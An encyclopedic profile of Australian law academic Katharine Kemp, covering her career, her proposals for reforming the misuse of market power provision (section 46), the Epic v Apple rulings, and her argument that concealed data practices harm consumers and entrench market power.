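# Katharine Kemp: Career and Work on Competition, Consumer and Privacy Law

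## Kemp's career in legal practice, South Africa and UNSW

Katharine Kemp is an Associate Professor in the Faculty of Law & Justice at UNSW Sydney (the University of New South Wales), where she researches competition, consumer protection and data privacy law. She leads the UNSW Public Interest Law & Tech Initiative (PILATI), a group of scholars who study how law and technology interact. Since 2024 she has also been a part-time member of the Australian Competition Tribunal, which reviews decisions of the national competition regulator. She worked in commercial legal practice before becoming an academic. Her early research focused on one provision of Australian competition law, and in recent years she has written mainly about what companies do with people's data.

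### The three fields of law

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), an independent federal authority established in 1995, enforces both competition and consumer law under the Competition and Consumer Act 2010. The competition rules protect rivalry between firms because it tends to bring lower prices, better products and more choice. The consumer rules protect buyers more directly, for example against misleading advertising. Data privacy has its own statute, the Privacy Act 1988, and its own regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). According to the OAIC's *Privacy rights in Australia*, the Privacy Act covers federal agencies, health services, businesses with an annual turnover of more than $3 million and some other organisations. They must follow 13 Australian Privacy Principles on handling personal information. Since February 2018, according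 to the Attorney-General's Department, they have also had to notify the OAIC and the individuals concerned when a data breach is likely to result in serious harm.

In practice, the roles of the OAIC and the ACCC overlap. A company that misdescribes what it does with its customers' data may have to answer to the OAIC for how it handles the data and to the ACCC for how it describes that handling. Much of Kemp's recent work concerns this overlap.

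The most important competition concept for Kemp's work is market power, which is a firm's ability to hold price above, or quality below, the competitive level for a sustained period without losing out to rivals. The ACCC's *About market power* gives the example of a business that owns the only cement works in a regional town. Bringing in cement from elsewhere is expensive, so the owner can charge more than it could with a competitor nearby. Australian law allows a firm to have market power, and even to charge high prices because of it.

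The limit comes from section 46 of the Competition and Consumer Act. Since 6 November 2017, the section has prohibited a firm with substantial market power from doing anything with the purpose, effect or likely effect of substantially lessening competition, according to the ACCC's *Guidelines on misuse of market power*. The owner of the cement works might breach the section by selling below cost for long enough to drive out a newcomer. Even a firm with a large market share lacks substantial market power if a competitor could easily set up in the same market, according to the ACCC's *Substantial market power*.

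### Practice and South Africa

Kemp holds a Bachelor of Commerce and a Bachelor of Laws with Honours from the University of Queensland, and a Master of Laws, cum laude, from Stellenbosch University in South Africa. She worked as a commercial lawyer at Allens, a large Australian law firm, and as a barrister at the Victorian Bar in Melbourne. According to the Australian Competition Tribunal's *Members Biographies*, she also spent six years in South Africa, during which she consulted to the country's Competition Commission. She later drew on this experience in Australia. When an Australian government review considered reforming section 46 in 2014, one of her two submissions presented the South African statute as a model, with its effects-based test and its defence for efficient conduct.

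She also co-wrote *Competition Law of South Africa* with PJ Sutherland, published by LexisNexis. Its date is uncertain. Her staff page, UNSW Sydney's *Associate Professor Katharine Kemp*, lists it under 2000, while the front matter of Kemp's *Misuse of Market Power* (2018) describes it as a loose-leaf running from 2005 to the present. A loose-leaf is a legal reference work in a binder, for which the publisher issues replacement pages as the law changes, so it can have more than one date. The later year fits the rest of her record better, since her first listed journal article, a comparison of English and German law on payment for post-employment restraints, appeared in the *Stellenbosch Law Review* in 2005. This is weak evidence, though, and the work itself may have begun in 2000.

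### The doctorate and the move into academia

In 2013, Kemp took up an Australian Postgraduate Award for a doctorate at UNSW, and a top-up scholarship that the law faculty gave to the highest-ranked holders of that award. Her thesis was on the misuse of market power, particularly how the law should distinguish harmful conduct by a powerful firm from hard but legitimate competition. Ross Buckley, a UNSW professor who works on financial technology, supervised the thesis with Rhonda Smith. Caron Beaton-Wells of the University of Melbourne and George Hay examined it.

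Kemp received several smaller awards in connection with her doctorate. In 2014 the Law Council of Australia's Business Law Section gave her the Gaire Blunt Scholarship for a competition law paper, and the Australia and New Zealand Law and History Society gave her the Bruce Kercher Scholarship so that she could deliver one on Australian legal history. She held the Garth Nettheim Doctoral Teaching Fellowship in 2015. In 2016 she received the UNSW PhD Excellence Award, which, according to UNSW Sydney, recognises a dissertation with the highest available grades.

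Her subject was highly topical. The government's Competition Policy Review recommended a new section 46 in March 2015, and Parliament rewrote the provision in 2017, the year after she finished. Kemp had taken part in the debate while still a student. Besides the South African submission, she sent the review a second one in 2014 that criticised the existing Australian test, and in 2016 she put her own alternative to the Australian Treasury and the New Zealand government. Cambridge University Press published the thesis as a book in 2018, with a foreword by Beaton-Wells. Kemp has continued to write submissions to governments, many of them for Australian inquiries, more often than is usual for a legal academic.

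Before she joined the faculty, Kemp was a Research Fellow on the UNSW Digital Financial Services Research Team. The team studied how to regulate services such as electronic money, mainly in developing countries, and she did fieldwork there, according to the older Hub profile, UNSW Allens Hub's *Dr Katharine Kemp*. She and Buckley published a 2017 article on the powers a regulator needs when an electronic money provider gets into trouble. In another article that year, on protecting consumers' financial data, they called the usual reliance on consent "flawed". That second article looks like the start of her move towards privacy, although she was still publishing mostly on section 46.

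Kemp was a Lecturer when the Cambridge book came out in 2018, then became a Senior Lecturer, and was an Associate Professor by 2024. In 2019 and 2020 she held a competitively funded UNSW Law Impact & Engagement Fellowship, under which she led research on whether Australia needs a general prohibition on unfair trade practices. She also led the UNSW Grand Challenge on Trust programme and edited its podcast series, *Trust Exercise*, released in December 2020.

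### The Allens Hub and PILATI

Much of this work took place around the UNSW Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation, a research centre that operated from 1 November 2017 to 1 June 2024. Its main sponsor was Allens, the firm where Kemp had once practised. Allens first committed to three years and, after a delay early in the pandemic, agreed to three more from June 2021. The Law Society of New South Wales separately paid for a five-year stream within the Hub on the future of the legal profession. In its last period the Hub had 63 members, who were UNSW staff, affiliates or research students. Members made 93 policy submissions over the Hub's lifetime, according to its final *Annual Report*.

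Kemp's position at the UNSW Allens Hub changed several times. She first co-led a research stream called "Data as a Source of Market Power" with Rob Nicholls of the UNSW Business School. The stream's title links her doctoral subject to her later one by suggesting that a company's data might shield it from competition. By 2022 the stream was no longer on the Hub's list of active projects, and the Hub's *Annual Report* for that year lists Kemp as its "sponsored scholar", which seems to have meant relief from teaching. The Hub had saved money by choosing its research fellow from UNSW's existing staff instead of hiring from outside, and it used part of that money to free up Kemp's time. That year she published on online consumer tracking and Privacy Act enforcement, among other topics.

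On 1 July 2023 she became Deputy Director, under the Hub's director, Lyria Bennett Moses, and held the post until the Hub closed eleven months later. According to the Hub's diary, in October 2023 she spoke at a Consumer Policy Research Centre webinar on making unfair practices illegal, joined a Treasury roundtable on the same question and presented at a forum on computational law in Beijing. She also gave interviews to the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, in late September on the review of the Privacy Act and in mid-October on cars that share personal data.

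The UNSW Allens Hub closed when its sponsorship from Allens ended. It announced with its final financial statement that its remaining funds would go to PILATI. Like the Hub, the new body is a community of scholars. It aims to work with civil society groups, government agencies, industry and the media, and to mentor students and early-career researchers. Some of Kemp's reports have since come from PILATI, including one on connected cars and domestic violence.

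Several online profiles do not reflect these changes. Competition Policy International's *Katharine Kemp* still lists her as co-leader of the data stream, and Startup Daily's *Katherine Kemp*, which misspells her first name in the heading, lists her as the Hub's Deputy Director. Neither position still exists.

### The Competition Tribunal

The federal government announced Kemp's appointment to the Australian Competition Tribunal for a five-year term on 13 September 2024. Treasury's *Appointments to the Australian Competition Tribunal* (2024) named two other appointees, David Byrne of the University of Melbourne and Flavio Menezes of the University of Queensland. Both are professors of economics, which made Kemp the only lawyer of the three.

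The Tribunal reviews certain decisions that the ACCC or a minister has already made. It does not try companies for breaking competition law; the ACCC takes those cases to court, including cases under section 46. If the ACCC refuses to let two companies merge, they can apply to the Tribunal, where a panel of three hears the matter. One is a presidential member, who must be a judge of the Federal Court, and the other two have a background in fields such as law, economics or commerce. Kemp is a non-presidential member. The panel has all the powers of the original decision-maker and can affirm the decision, set it aside or vary it, according to the Australian Competition Tribunal's *About the Tribunal*. The Tribunal also reviews the ACCC's decisions to authorise conduct that would otherwise be unlawful, and decisions on when the owner of nationally significant infrastructure, such as a telecommunications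 network, must give other companies access.

The Tribunal's role has grown since Kemp's appointment. It now reviews the ACCC's decisions under a new merger regime, which became mandatory in Australia on 1 January 2026. In March 2026, the government appointed four Federal Court judges as part-time Deputy Presidents, which Treasury's *Experienced Federal Court judges appointed to key competition body* (2026) linked to this expanded role.

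### Advisory work, awards and teaching

Outside the Tribunal, Kemp sits on the Advisory Committee for the NSW Information & Privacy Commission, which oversees privacy at state level. She also sits on the Research Committee of Australia's Consumer Policy Research Centre and has co-written a report with the Centre. In earlier or more occasional roles, she has represented Australia as a Non-Government Advisor to the International Competition Network, a forum of the world's competition agencies, and served on the advisory board of the Future of Finance Initiative in India. *Katharine Kemp*, a speaker profile from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, also lists her on the editorial board of *TechREG Chronicle*, a journal on technology regulation.

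Kemp received her most prominent award, the Emerging Leader Award at the national *Australian Financial Review* Higher Education Awards, on 22 August 2023, seven weeks into her time as Deputy Director. That December, the Australian New Zealand Consumer Law Roundtable judged her presentation the most outstanding by an established academic. University College London made her a Distinguished Visiting Scholar in 2025.

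At UNSW, Kemp convenes and teaches Data Privacy Law. She also teaches Governance for Responsible AI and Contracts, the latter being closer to her years in commercial practice. She has run a postgraduate course on financial law in the age of fintech, which is close to her earlier research on digital financial services. AI is otherwise a small part of her record: a 2025 article on the competition and consumer issues that AI foundation models raise, a 2024 conference paper, and contributions to several joint submissions to parliamentary and government inquiries. One of her doctoral students is writing on cartels in the petroleum industry and another on data privacy law in South Asia. A third, Anthony Ross, is studying how a prohibition on unfair trade practices might reshape Australian privacy law. Kemp's 2019 fellowship was on the same subject.

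## Her case for reforming Australia's misuse of market power law

Kemp's early work is about how the law should distinguish between two ways a large firm can drive a competitor out of business. The firm may make a better or cheaper product, which benefits customers. Or it may stop the competitor from making its offer at all, for instance by buying up a material the competitor needs, which deprives customers of a choice. Both harm the competitor, so a court cannot use that harm to tell them apart.

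In *A Third Way*, a submission to the Treasury, Kemp (2016) argued that a powerful firm suppresses rivalry when it significantly impairs its competitors' ability or incentive to compete for future sales. A competitor that merely loses a sale to a cheaper product can still compete for the next one. She accepted that the law should leave market power itself alone, partly because the prospect of high profits gives firms a reason to innovate. She argued that it should target conduct that protects or extends that power without a proportionate benefit to consumers.

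### Section 46 before 2017

Under the old section 46, a claimant had to prove that a firm had substantial market power and had "taken advantage" of it for a prohibited purpose. The prohibited purposes were eliminating or substantially damaging a competitor, keeping someone out of a market, and deterring someone from competing. These purposes did little to separate good conduct from bad because, as Kemp (2017) pointed out in *The Big Chill*, any competitive firm would like to eliminate its competitors. The distinction therefore depended mostly on the words "take advantage".

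Courts often applied the take advantage test by asking whether a firm without substantial market power could profitably have done the same thing. The reasoning was that competition makes waste unprofitable, so conduct that is profitable in a competitive market is probably efficient. American lawyers have similar tests based on profit, but those tests depend on whether the conduct would be profitable even if it gave the firm no extra market power. Kemp thought the Australian test caught even less conduct than the American ones, which most American commentators already considered too narrow for general use.

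Kemp argued that the law's "taking advantage" test rested on a wrong assumption. A firm with little market power can also threaten a new competitor or obtain a patent by fraud, so a powerful firm that does either may not be "taking advantage" of its market power. The same act can also have different effects depending on who does it. A newcomer may bid high for an essential material to enter a market, while the established firm may bid up the price of the same material to keep the newcomer out. Kemp also saw no justification for the Australian courts' distinction between market power and financial power, which allowed a firm to lawfully use its "deep pockets" to shut out a competitor.

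Her best evidence is the *Rural Press* case, which the High Court decided in 2003. Rural Press, a newspaper publisher with a near-monopoly, repeatedly threatened a new competitor, the *River News*, which then left the market. The High Court held that Rural Press had not misused its market power under section 46 as it then stood, even though the majority held, under another provision, that the resulting arrangement between the publishers had substantially lessened competition. The arrangement had deprived readers of a wider range of news and advertisers of lower rates.

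Kemp developed her criticism in a 2015 article, "The Case Against 'French J's Arsonist'". The title refers to an example given by Justice Robert French, in which a powerful firm that has a competitor's factory burned down does not take advantage of its market power, because anyone can hire an arsonist. The example depends on the law requiring a link between the firm's power and its conduct, and Kemp found that the courts had not settled what that link was. They might require proof that a weaker firm could not have done the same thing, that market power made the conduct more profitable, or that the conduct was profitable because it protected the firm's power. More than forty years after Parliament enacted the provision, a firm could still be liable under one reading but not another.

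Kemp counted 13 parliamentary and independent reviews that had considered the section since the 1970s, along with a 1984 government green paper. Only the green paper had recommended an effects test before 2014. In March 2015, the Competition Policy Review, usually called the Harper Review after its chair, economist Ian Harper, concluded that the take advantage test was not "fit for purpose" because it was uncertain and allowed too much harmful conduct. The review proposed the present test, which covers conduct with the purpose, effect or likely effect of substantially lessening competition.

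### The dispute over an effects test

Large retailers and the Business Council of Australia opposed the change. The retailers argued that a firm cannot predict the outcome of every strategy, or how a court will later interpret mixed results. For example, a supermarket planning a price cut knows its own costs, but not whether two of its competitors will still be open in three years. If the law might punish it for the outcome, it may cut prices less, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Graeme Samuel, a former chairman of the ACCC, and the economist Stephen King went further and suggested that the new test would stop an efficient business from beating its competitors with better and cheaper products.

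Supporters of the effects test included the ACCC and Allan Fels, another of its former chairmen. They could point out that the phrase "substantially lessening competition" already appeared in several other provisions and that courts had interpreted it for decades. Under the courts' decisions, a competitor's failure does not by itself make a market less competitive. The court compares the market's likely future with and without the conduct, and the claimant has to prove the difference. Kemp agreed and thought that the critics had often overstated their case. Firms compete by lowering prices and improving products, so this conduct would normally pass the test easily.

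She conceded that an effects test might deter some beneficial conduct. Because a court could judge a firm by what actually happened, a firm that redesigned a product in good faith, making it incompatible with other companies' accessories, might become liable if the hoped-for benefits never arrived. Courts had also read a "likely" effect to mean only a "real chance or possibility", and the word "substantially" was vague. In a 1987 case, a court found that a supplier's refusal to sell one brand of ski boot to one discount retailer was likely to substantially lessen competition, even though other brands held two-thirds of the market.

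The last weakness was that the proposed wording did not require a firm to have excluded anyone, a point the competition lawyer Brent Fisse had also raised. A company might stop selling a material to manufacturers because it needed the whole supply for its own new product. Competition in the old market would fall, although the company had not suppressed any competitor.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on whether permitting harmful conduct does more damage than prohibiting good conduct. The American scholar and judge Frank Easterbrook argued in 1984 that courts should prefer to let some harmful conduct pass, because markets tend to correct it, while a mistaken ruling against good conduct becomes a precedent. Kemp treated this argument with some caution. American defendants face juries and triple damages, which Australian defendants in these cases do not. She also argued in her 2016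 submission that small competitors innovate too, and that lenient rules let powerful firms shut them out. Because she compared legal rules, her work could show where a chilling effect might arise but not how large it would be.

### Objective anticompetitive purpose

By late 2015, Treasurer Scott Morrison was complaining that the debate had become "binary", with each side insisting on all of the Harper proposal or none of it. Under the compromise Kemp proposed on 12 February 2016, a court would decide whether a firm's conduct, assessed objectively, had the purpose of enhancing or prolonging its market power by suppressing rivalry, without creating proportionate benefits for consumers.

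Under this test, "purpose" means what the conduct was designed to achieve, which the court works out from the nature of the conduct and the state of the market rather than from what the managers were thinking. Neither an email about crushing a competitor nor a sincere belief that the plan was harmless would determine whether the firm was liable. Kemp therefore also rejected the Treasury's suggested option of prohibiting only conduct with the purpose of substantially lessening competition. Courts had read "purpose" in neighbouring provisions as the firm's actual state of mind, so a firm might escape liability because it had misunderstood its own conduct or had not thought about it.

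The court would rely on information reasonably available to the firm when it acted. This was her answer to the retailers, who would no longer have to predict exactly how a market would turn out. The court would still consider evidence about likely effects, but it would do so to find the most plausible explanation for the conduct rather than to calculate a net result.

Kemp would replace fine balancing with proportionality. Under fine balancing, if a new design shuts out accessory makers, a court may have to weigh weaker price competition against more innovation, and the two have no common unit. Kemp would instead have the firm consider, before it acts, whether its plan plausibly benefits consumers, whether it could get the same benefit in a way that restricts competitors significantly less, and whether the likely restriction is out of proportion to the benefit. Where nobody can offer a plausible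 benefit, as with the threats in *Rural Press*, the court would condemn the conduct without studying its effects in detail.

The proposal has its own difficulties. Kemp acknowledged that an economist might find it indistinguishable from a test of likely effect. Judges would also still have to compare unlike things, though less precisely. She had criticised "taking advantage" because courts had to infer it and could not observe it, but they would have to infer objective purpose too. Her test would be more certain than the old one only if judges tended to agree on the most plausible explanation for a firm's conduct.

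### Pricing below cost under the three tests

Suppose the only cement works in a regional town sells cement for $150 a tonne and spends $100 a tonne on fuel, materials and other variable costs. A newcomer opens nearby, and the old works cuts its price to $80. After a year the newcomer closes, and the old works raises its price back to $150.

The result is hard to predict under the "take advantage" test. A court might say that no firm in a competitive market would sell at a loss for a year, because it could never raise its price afterwards to recover the losses. But the owner could reply that any firm with enough cash can do this, so the business had used its cash rather than its market power.

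Under the effects test, the court compares the town's future with and without the price cut. Two producers would probably have gone on competing without the cut, but after it only one remains and the price is $150 again, so the owner would probably lose the case. Kemp expected claimants to rely on the below-cost price as a sign of purpose or likely effect, since firms rarely accept such losses unless they expect to recoup them.

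Kemp's test leads to the same result, but the court would judge the price cut from the owner's position at the time. Unless the owner can offer another plausible reason for losing $20 on every tonne, the best explanation is that it meant to remove the newcomer and charge more later. The benefit to buyers of a year of cheap cement is small compared with the harm of paying $150 a tonne for many years.

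The tests differ more if the owner cuts its price only to $110, which is still above its costs, and the newcomer closes because its own costs are $115. The take advantage test would probably protect the owner, since firms in competitive markets routinely charge such prices. So would Kemp's test, because the owner's lower production costs explain the price. The owner would probably win under the effects test too, but it could not be sure, because economists have identified circumstances in which a price above cost can exclude competitors and harm consumers. American courts avoid this uncertainty by treating such prices as lawful. South African law allows a finding against the firm but normally no fine for a first offence. The Harper proposal had neither safeguard, so a cautious owner might keep its price at $120.

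### What Parliament enacted

The government announced in March 2016 that it would adopt the Harper proposal, and it introduced a bill that December. The first version required courts to consider how far the conduct lessened competition and how far it increased it, for example through efficiency or innovation. The government later removed this requirement on the advice of a Senate committee, which wanted a simpler provision that matched the others in the Act. Parliament passed the new section 46 in 2017.

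Kemp had argued for removing the take advantage test, and the reform removed it. She had also supported letting firms apply to the ACCC for authorisation in advance, which became possible for conduct under section 46, although she warned that a firm can hardly delay a price cut while it waits for an answer. Otherwise the law differs greatly from her proposal. It does not require that the firm suppressed its competitors' rivalry, it has no express test of proportionality, and a firm can be liable for an effect it could not have foreseen. On her reading, courts can count efficiency in the firm's favour only if it increases rivalry in the market where the harm occurred.

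By the time her thesis came out as a book, *Misuse of Market Power: Rationale and Reform*, Australia had already reformed the law, but not in the way she preferred. She had already argued in a 2017 article for objective anticompetitive purpose as a standard for American monopolisation law, so the idea did not depend on the wording of the Australian section.

Kemp's later work analysed the new section as enacted. In *Causation in Misuse of Market Power Claims*, Kemp (2021) explained that the claimant no longer has to connect the firm's market power with its conduct. The relevant link is now between the conduct and the actual or likely lessening of competition. This link can be hard to establish if there are several causes, as when the cement newcomer faces both a price cut and a slump in local building. Kemp proposed approaches to cases with several causes, cases in which a firm uses its power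 in one market to gain an advantage in another, and cases involving platforms that serve several groups of users.

### The first judgments

The first contested judgments under the new section involved such platforms. In August 2020, Epic Games added its own payment system to its game *Fortnite*, avoiding the commission of about 30 per cent that Apple and Google charged on in-app purchases. Both companies removed the game from their app stores, according to the ACCC, and Epic sued. On 12 August 2025, Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court found that both companies had misused their market power. Apple had done so by restricting how developers could distribute apps and take payments, according to *Epic Games, Inc v Apple Inc*, a case page on the legal reference site Australian Competition Law.

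The judge read the amendment much as Kemp had in 2021. He observed that the section requires no express causal link between a firm's power and its conduct, according to a passage of the judgment quoted by Maurice Blackburn, a law firm that ran a related class action. This probably helped Epic, because courts applying the old law sometimes compared a firm's conduct with its conduct before it became powerful, and Apple had controlled the distribution of iPhone apps since the App Store opened in 2008.

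Apple prohibited other app stores on its devices, while Google allowed them only through "side loading" (installing software from outside the official store), according to Banco Chambers' *Federal Court delivers judgment in Epic Games v Apple and Google litigation*. Lawyers Weekly's *Judgment brings end to Epic Games action against Apple, Google* reported that the judge still found both companies had a substantial degree of market power.

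On 22 October 2026, the Federal Court of Australia granted injunctions against Apple in *Epic Games Inc v Apple Inc (No 2)* (2026). Apple must allow other app stores and payment systems, according to Information Age's *Apple ordered to allow third-party app stores in Australia* (2026). It must also readmit *Fortnite* if Epic applies in writing. The broader changes are due to begin in March 2027, as EconoTimes' *Australian Court Orders Apple to Readmit Fortnite After Competition Ruling* (2026) reported. In a separate judgment that day, *Anthony v Apple Inc (No 2)* (2026), the judge dealt with developers' and users' claims that they had been overcharged, which depended on what the commissions would have been without the unlawful conduct.

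Claimants use section 46 more than they used to. Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, counted 18 cases since late 2017. Sixteen of them involved private litigants, who had rarely used the old section. Many of the 18 cases have settled or are still in court. The ACCC's case against Mastercard went to a hearing in May and June 2026, according to Australian Competition Law's *Competition Law Cases*. The ACCC alleges that Mastercard deterred businesses from sending debit card payments through the eftpos network, which is often cheaper.

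Supporters of the reform can say that the section now works against conduct that the old test might have missed. It is harder to say whether consumers have gained, because the main changes to Apple's store have not yet begun. There is also no good measure of the chilling effect. Counting cases does not help, because a price cut that a firm decided not to make never reaches court. But the Epic judgments did not punish anyone for low prices or for a failed innovation, the outcomes that critics had feared most. Delay is a more obvious problem, since Epic sued Apple in November 2020 and waited almost six years for its injunctions. RNZ (2025) reported that the ACCC was still calling for further reform after the 2025 judgments.

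## Why she argues that privacy matters to competition law

Competition authorities usually look for harm in higher prices, but a search engine or a social network charges its users nothing. Kemp argues that such a company can still harm its users and protect its market power through what it does with their data. She came to this view over about three years, starting with work on loans in developing countries.

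### From consumer finance to digital platforms

Many people in developing countries have no formal credit history, and some lenders now use other data to decide whether to offer them credit. In 2017 Kemp and Buckley wrote that the risks of this include data theft, fraud and possible exclusion from financial services, according to the abstract in barnoldlaw's *Consumer Data Consent* (2018). Lenders often justify their use of the data by saying that the customer agreed to it. Kemp criticised this justification at a forum in Berlin in April 2017, as UNSW's *Protecting Consumer Data and Privacy* (2017) reported, and she and Buckley call it the "flawed consent model" in the title of their article.

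In 2018 she made submissions on open banking, which lets customers have their bank send their data to another company. She also made submissions to the ACCC's Digital Platforms Inquiry, which published its final report in 2019. The inquiry dealt with privacy and market power together, which brought her newer subject, privacy, into her original field, competition law. She presented an argument combining the two at a seminar in late 2019, according to Australian Competition Law's *Kemp on concealed data practices* (2019). She also set it out in a working paper, *Concealed Data Practices and Competition Law* (2019), and a *European Competition Journal* article, *Concealed data practices and competition law* (2020).

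### Why notice and choice fails

Privacy law in the United States, and to a large extent in Australia, relies on notice and choice, in which a firm publishes its privacy terms and the consumer accepts or refuses them. Kemp pointed out that this model became prominent in the 1970s, when firms kept paper records and a customer could have a fair idea of who held what information about them. Now a phone, a credit card and a fitness tracker all produce records, and data brokers the customer has never dealt with can buy and combine them.

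Consumers have little power to refuse privacy terms, which are take-it-or-leave-it. Firms often reserve the right to change the terms later, leaving customers to check the website for updates. Kemp cited an estimate that the average person would need 244 hours a year to read every privacy policy that applies to them. The ACCC also found that 36 per cent of Australian consumers mistakenly believed that having a privacy policy meant a company would not share their information with anyone else.

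Kemp's main point is that reading privacy policies carefully would not help much. A typical policy opens with a reassurance that the company cares about privacy. Further down, it may allow the company to share data with anyone who has a "common commercial interest", without specifying how many companies that covers or what they will do with the data. In the working paper, Kemp included a mock food label written in this style to show how unacceptable it would be on a packet of snacks.

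Kemp uses the term "concealed data practices" for cases where a firm's terms give weak privacy protection and the firm hides how far those terms reach, what it does under them and the consequences for consumers. One of her examples is HealthEngine, an Australian app for booking medical appointments. According to an ABC News report she cited, the company sold information about patients' conditions and symptoms to law firms without the patients' knowledge, and the law firms then pursued them with offers to handle personal injury claims. Patients could judge how convenient the booking was, but not how using the app would affect their privacy.

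### The costs to consumers

Kemp argued that weak privacy terms impose objective costs, meaning costs that do not depend on how a person feels about privacy. An economist might object that some of those patients would not have minded, so the harm depends on taste. In reply, Kemp compared such terms to a program that a service makes its users install and that leaves their computers open to hackers. Most users will never notice, and those who lose money may never learn why, but the program makes the service worse whatever they think about privacy.

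A firm that collects more information, keeps it longer and shares it with more companies increases the risk of a data breach, whether through theft or accidental release. About 11 per cent of Australians had been victims of identity theft by 2016, and some victims spend years clearing their names. Kemp counts the added risk as a harm even if no breach occurs. She compares it to medical negligence that makes a patient more likely to fall ill, an argument she took from the American scholars Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron.

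Another harm is exposure. Someone who types their details into a website may not realise that the company also records how fast they scroll and where the mouse stops. Data brokers can combine such records with others to infer a person's illness, debts or sexual orientation. They can also attach names to data that people gave anonymously. During the COVID-19 pandemic, South Korean authorities published supposedly anonymous travel histories of people who had tested positive, and internet users identified and hounded some of them.

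Firms can also use the information against the customer. Data brokers have traded lists with names such as "Financially Challenged" and "Diabetes Interest". Sellers can use such profiles to charge someone more, exclude them from an offer or advertise to them when they are vulnerable. The comparison with insecure software is weaker here because some people gain from profiling. An insurer that charges risky drivers more may charge careful drivers less, whereas no honest user benefits from a computer that is open to hackers. This makes it harder to say that profiling harms consumers in general.

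### How concealment protects market power

If a service's privacy worsens while its price stays the same, its quality-adjusted price (the price after accounting for quality) rises. Suppose a free fitness app passes its users' heart-rate records to data brokers, creating risks that cost the average user the equivalent of $5 a month. A competitor collects almost no data, so it earns little from advertising and has to charge $3. Most users would choose the competitor if they could see both costs. But they see only the prices, $0 and $3, so the free app could weaken its privacy terms and raise the hidden cost to $6 without losing any users.

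Part of Kemp's point is that no one knows the $5 figure in practice. Consumers will not pay to avoid a cost they cannot assess, so a company that offers better privacy gets no reward for it. Other companies then have a reason to weaken their privacy terms and earn more from advertisers, which Kemp described as a possible "race to the bottom".

Large platforms gain the most from concealing their data practices. A social network with detailed data about its users can charge advertisers more and spend the money on features that attract more users, who then supply more data. A new network already struggles because people want to join the one their friends use. Kemp argued that concealment makes it even harder for the new network to compete, since users who might have left the established one over its data practices never learn of them. The harm can also spread to other markets. A retailer that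 has bought a shopper's profile may focus on working out how much that shopper will tolerate, when it might otherwise have had to offer better value.

Part of the platform's advantage is legitimate, because more data can make a service better. Kemp's claim that concealment helps firms keep market power "by means other than superior efficiency" therefore depends on how many users would leave if they knew the terms. She explained why that number might be large but did not estimate it.

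### The German Facebook case and Australian law

In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, restricted how Facebook could collect and combine data. Facebook's terms allowed it to link a user's account to data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites, even if the user had blocked tracking in their browser. The authority found that Facebook had abused its dominant position by imposing exploitative terms on people who had little alternative. It did not have to show that Facebook had misled them.

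The dispute continued for more than five years. In 2023 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that competition authorities may consider breaches of privacy law when they investigate a dominant firm. By the time the German case ended in October 2024, Meta, Facebook's parent company, no longer required users to accept unlimited collection and linking of their data to use the service, according to Bamberger and Corren's *Untangling Privacy and Competition* (2026).

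The same case would be harder to bring in Australia. European law prohibits a dominant firm from exploiting its customers directly through excessive prices or unfair terms. Kemp read section 46 as arguably covering only conduct that excludes competitors or suppresses their rivalry, although this limit is not explicit in its wording. American monopolisation law has a similar limit. A platform that only worsens its own privacy terms may leave its competitors as free to compete as before.

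The usual argument for leaving exploitation alone is that the market should correct it, because competitors can offer a better deal when a firm charges too much. Kemp replied that this is unlikely to happen with privacy while consumers cannot tell which deal is better. Her point is a good reason for authorities to pay attention, but it does not make hidden terms a breach of section 46. Kemp accepted that concealed data practices might not break competition law on their own.

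### What she asks of competition authorities

Kemp instead wants authorities to consider these practices when they investigate a market, a merger or a powerful firm's conduct. The 2019 working paper proposed four ways to do this, including not treating people's use of a service as proof that they like its privacy terms, and counting the quality of privacy along with price and innovation when assessing competition and market power.

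Kemp argues that authorities should also treat a further loss of competition on privacy as more serious where concealment has already weakened that competition. For example, a dominant platform might breach section 46 by removing privacy apps from its store, and a merger might be unlawful because it eliminates a competitor with better privacy. Authorities can also use their investigative powers to find out what companies do with data, which few consumers could do themselves, and explain it to the public.

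The 2020 article also discussed data portability, the right to move one's data between companies, as in open banking. Kemp supported it because it makes switching easier, but she wanted strict safeguards. Australian banks had complained that technology platforms would receive banking data and give nothing in return. Kemp rejected their call for reciprocity because portability was meant to give customers more control, and the banks' proposal would spread customers' data further.

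### Objections to counting privacy

Some critics think that privacy does not belong in competition law. By Kemp's account, Geoffrey Manne and Ben Sperry argued in 2015 that weaker privacy harms only a small group of sensitive consumers who have not used the available tools to protect themselves. Daniel Sokol and Roisin Comerford argued in 2016 that competition law exists to promote economic efficiency, measured by price and output, and that other laws should deal with privacy. Manne and Sperry also raised a practical difficulty. If a search engine used more data to give better results, an authority would have to weigh the better results against the weaker privacy, two aspects of quality that consumers value differently.

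Kemp answers that a greater risk of fraud harms anyone, whatever their preferences. Authorities already credit free services with benefits that nobody can measure in dollars. She argued that they should also count the harms and ask whether these are proportionate to the benefits, as in her proposal for section 46. This approach avoids false precision, but the critics could fairly say that it leaves a great deal to judgement.

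Another objection is that people say in surveys that they worry about privacy but keep using the services that worry them. The economist Justus Haucap argued that what people do is better evidence than what they say, and that it is hard to see how a company exploits users who willingly share their data. Kemp replied that consent to privacy terms reveals very little, because it is often passive, its consequences are complicated and mostly invisible, and companies promote it. Her reply is a convincing reason to distrust the behaviour as evidence, but it does not show that informed consumers would choose more privacy. Surveys cannot settle that either, because respondents can ask for privacy without giving anything up.

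Other scholars agree with Kemp that consumers get a bad deal, but they see data as the price consumers pay. On this view, a free service resembles one that secretly charges the user's bank account, and some of these scholars want companies to pay people what their data is worth. Kemp thinks the focus should be on what consumers could lose, because misuse of a person's data could harm that person greatly even if the data is worth very little to a company. She therefore prefers to treat data collection as a cost that lowers the quality of the service.

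A more basic objection to the idea of payment is that nobody should be able to sell a fundamental right, just as nobody may sell a kidney. Kemp called this a vital debate but left it aside, because she wanted to show that concealed data practices fail even by the standards of people who believe in free markets.

### Whether competition law works against privacy

Bamberger and Corren, law professors at Berkeley and Bar-Ilan University, criticise the use of competition law from the opposite position. They want much stronger privacy protection and think competition law tends to weaken it. One reason is that competition authorities often want more companies to have people's data. In September 2025 an American court ordered Google, which had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search, to share some of its search index and user-interaction data with competitors. This may help a new search engine,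 but more companies will then hold data about what people do online.

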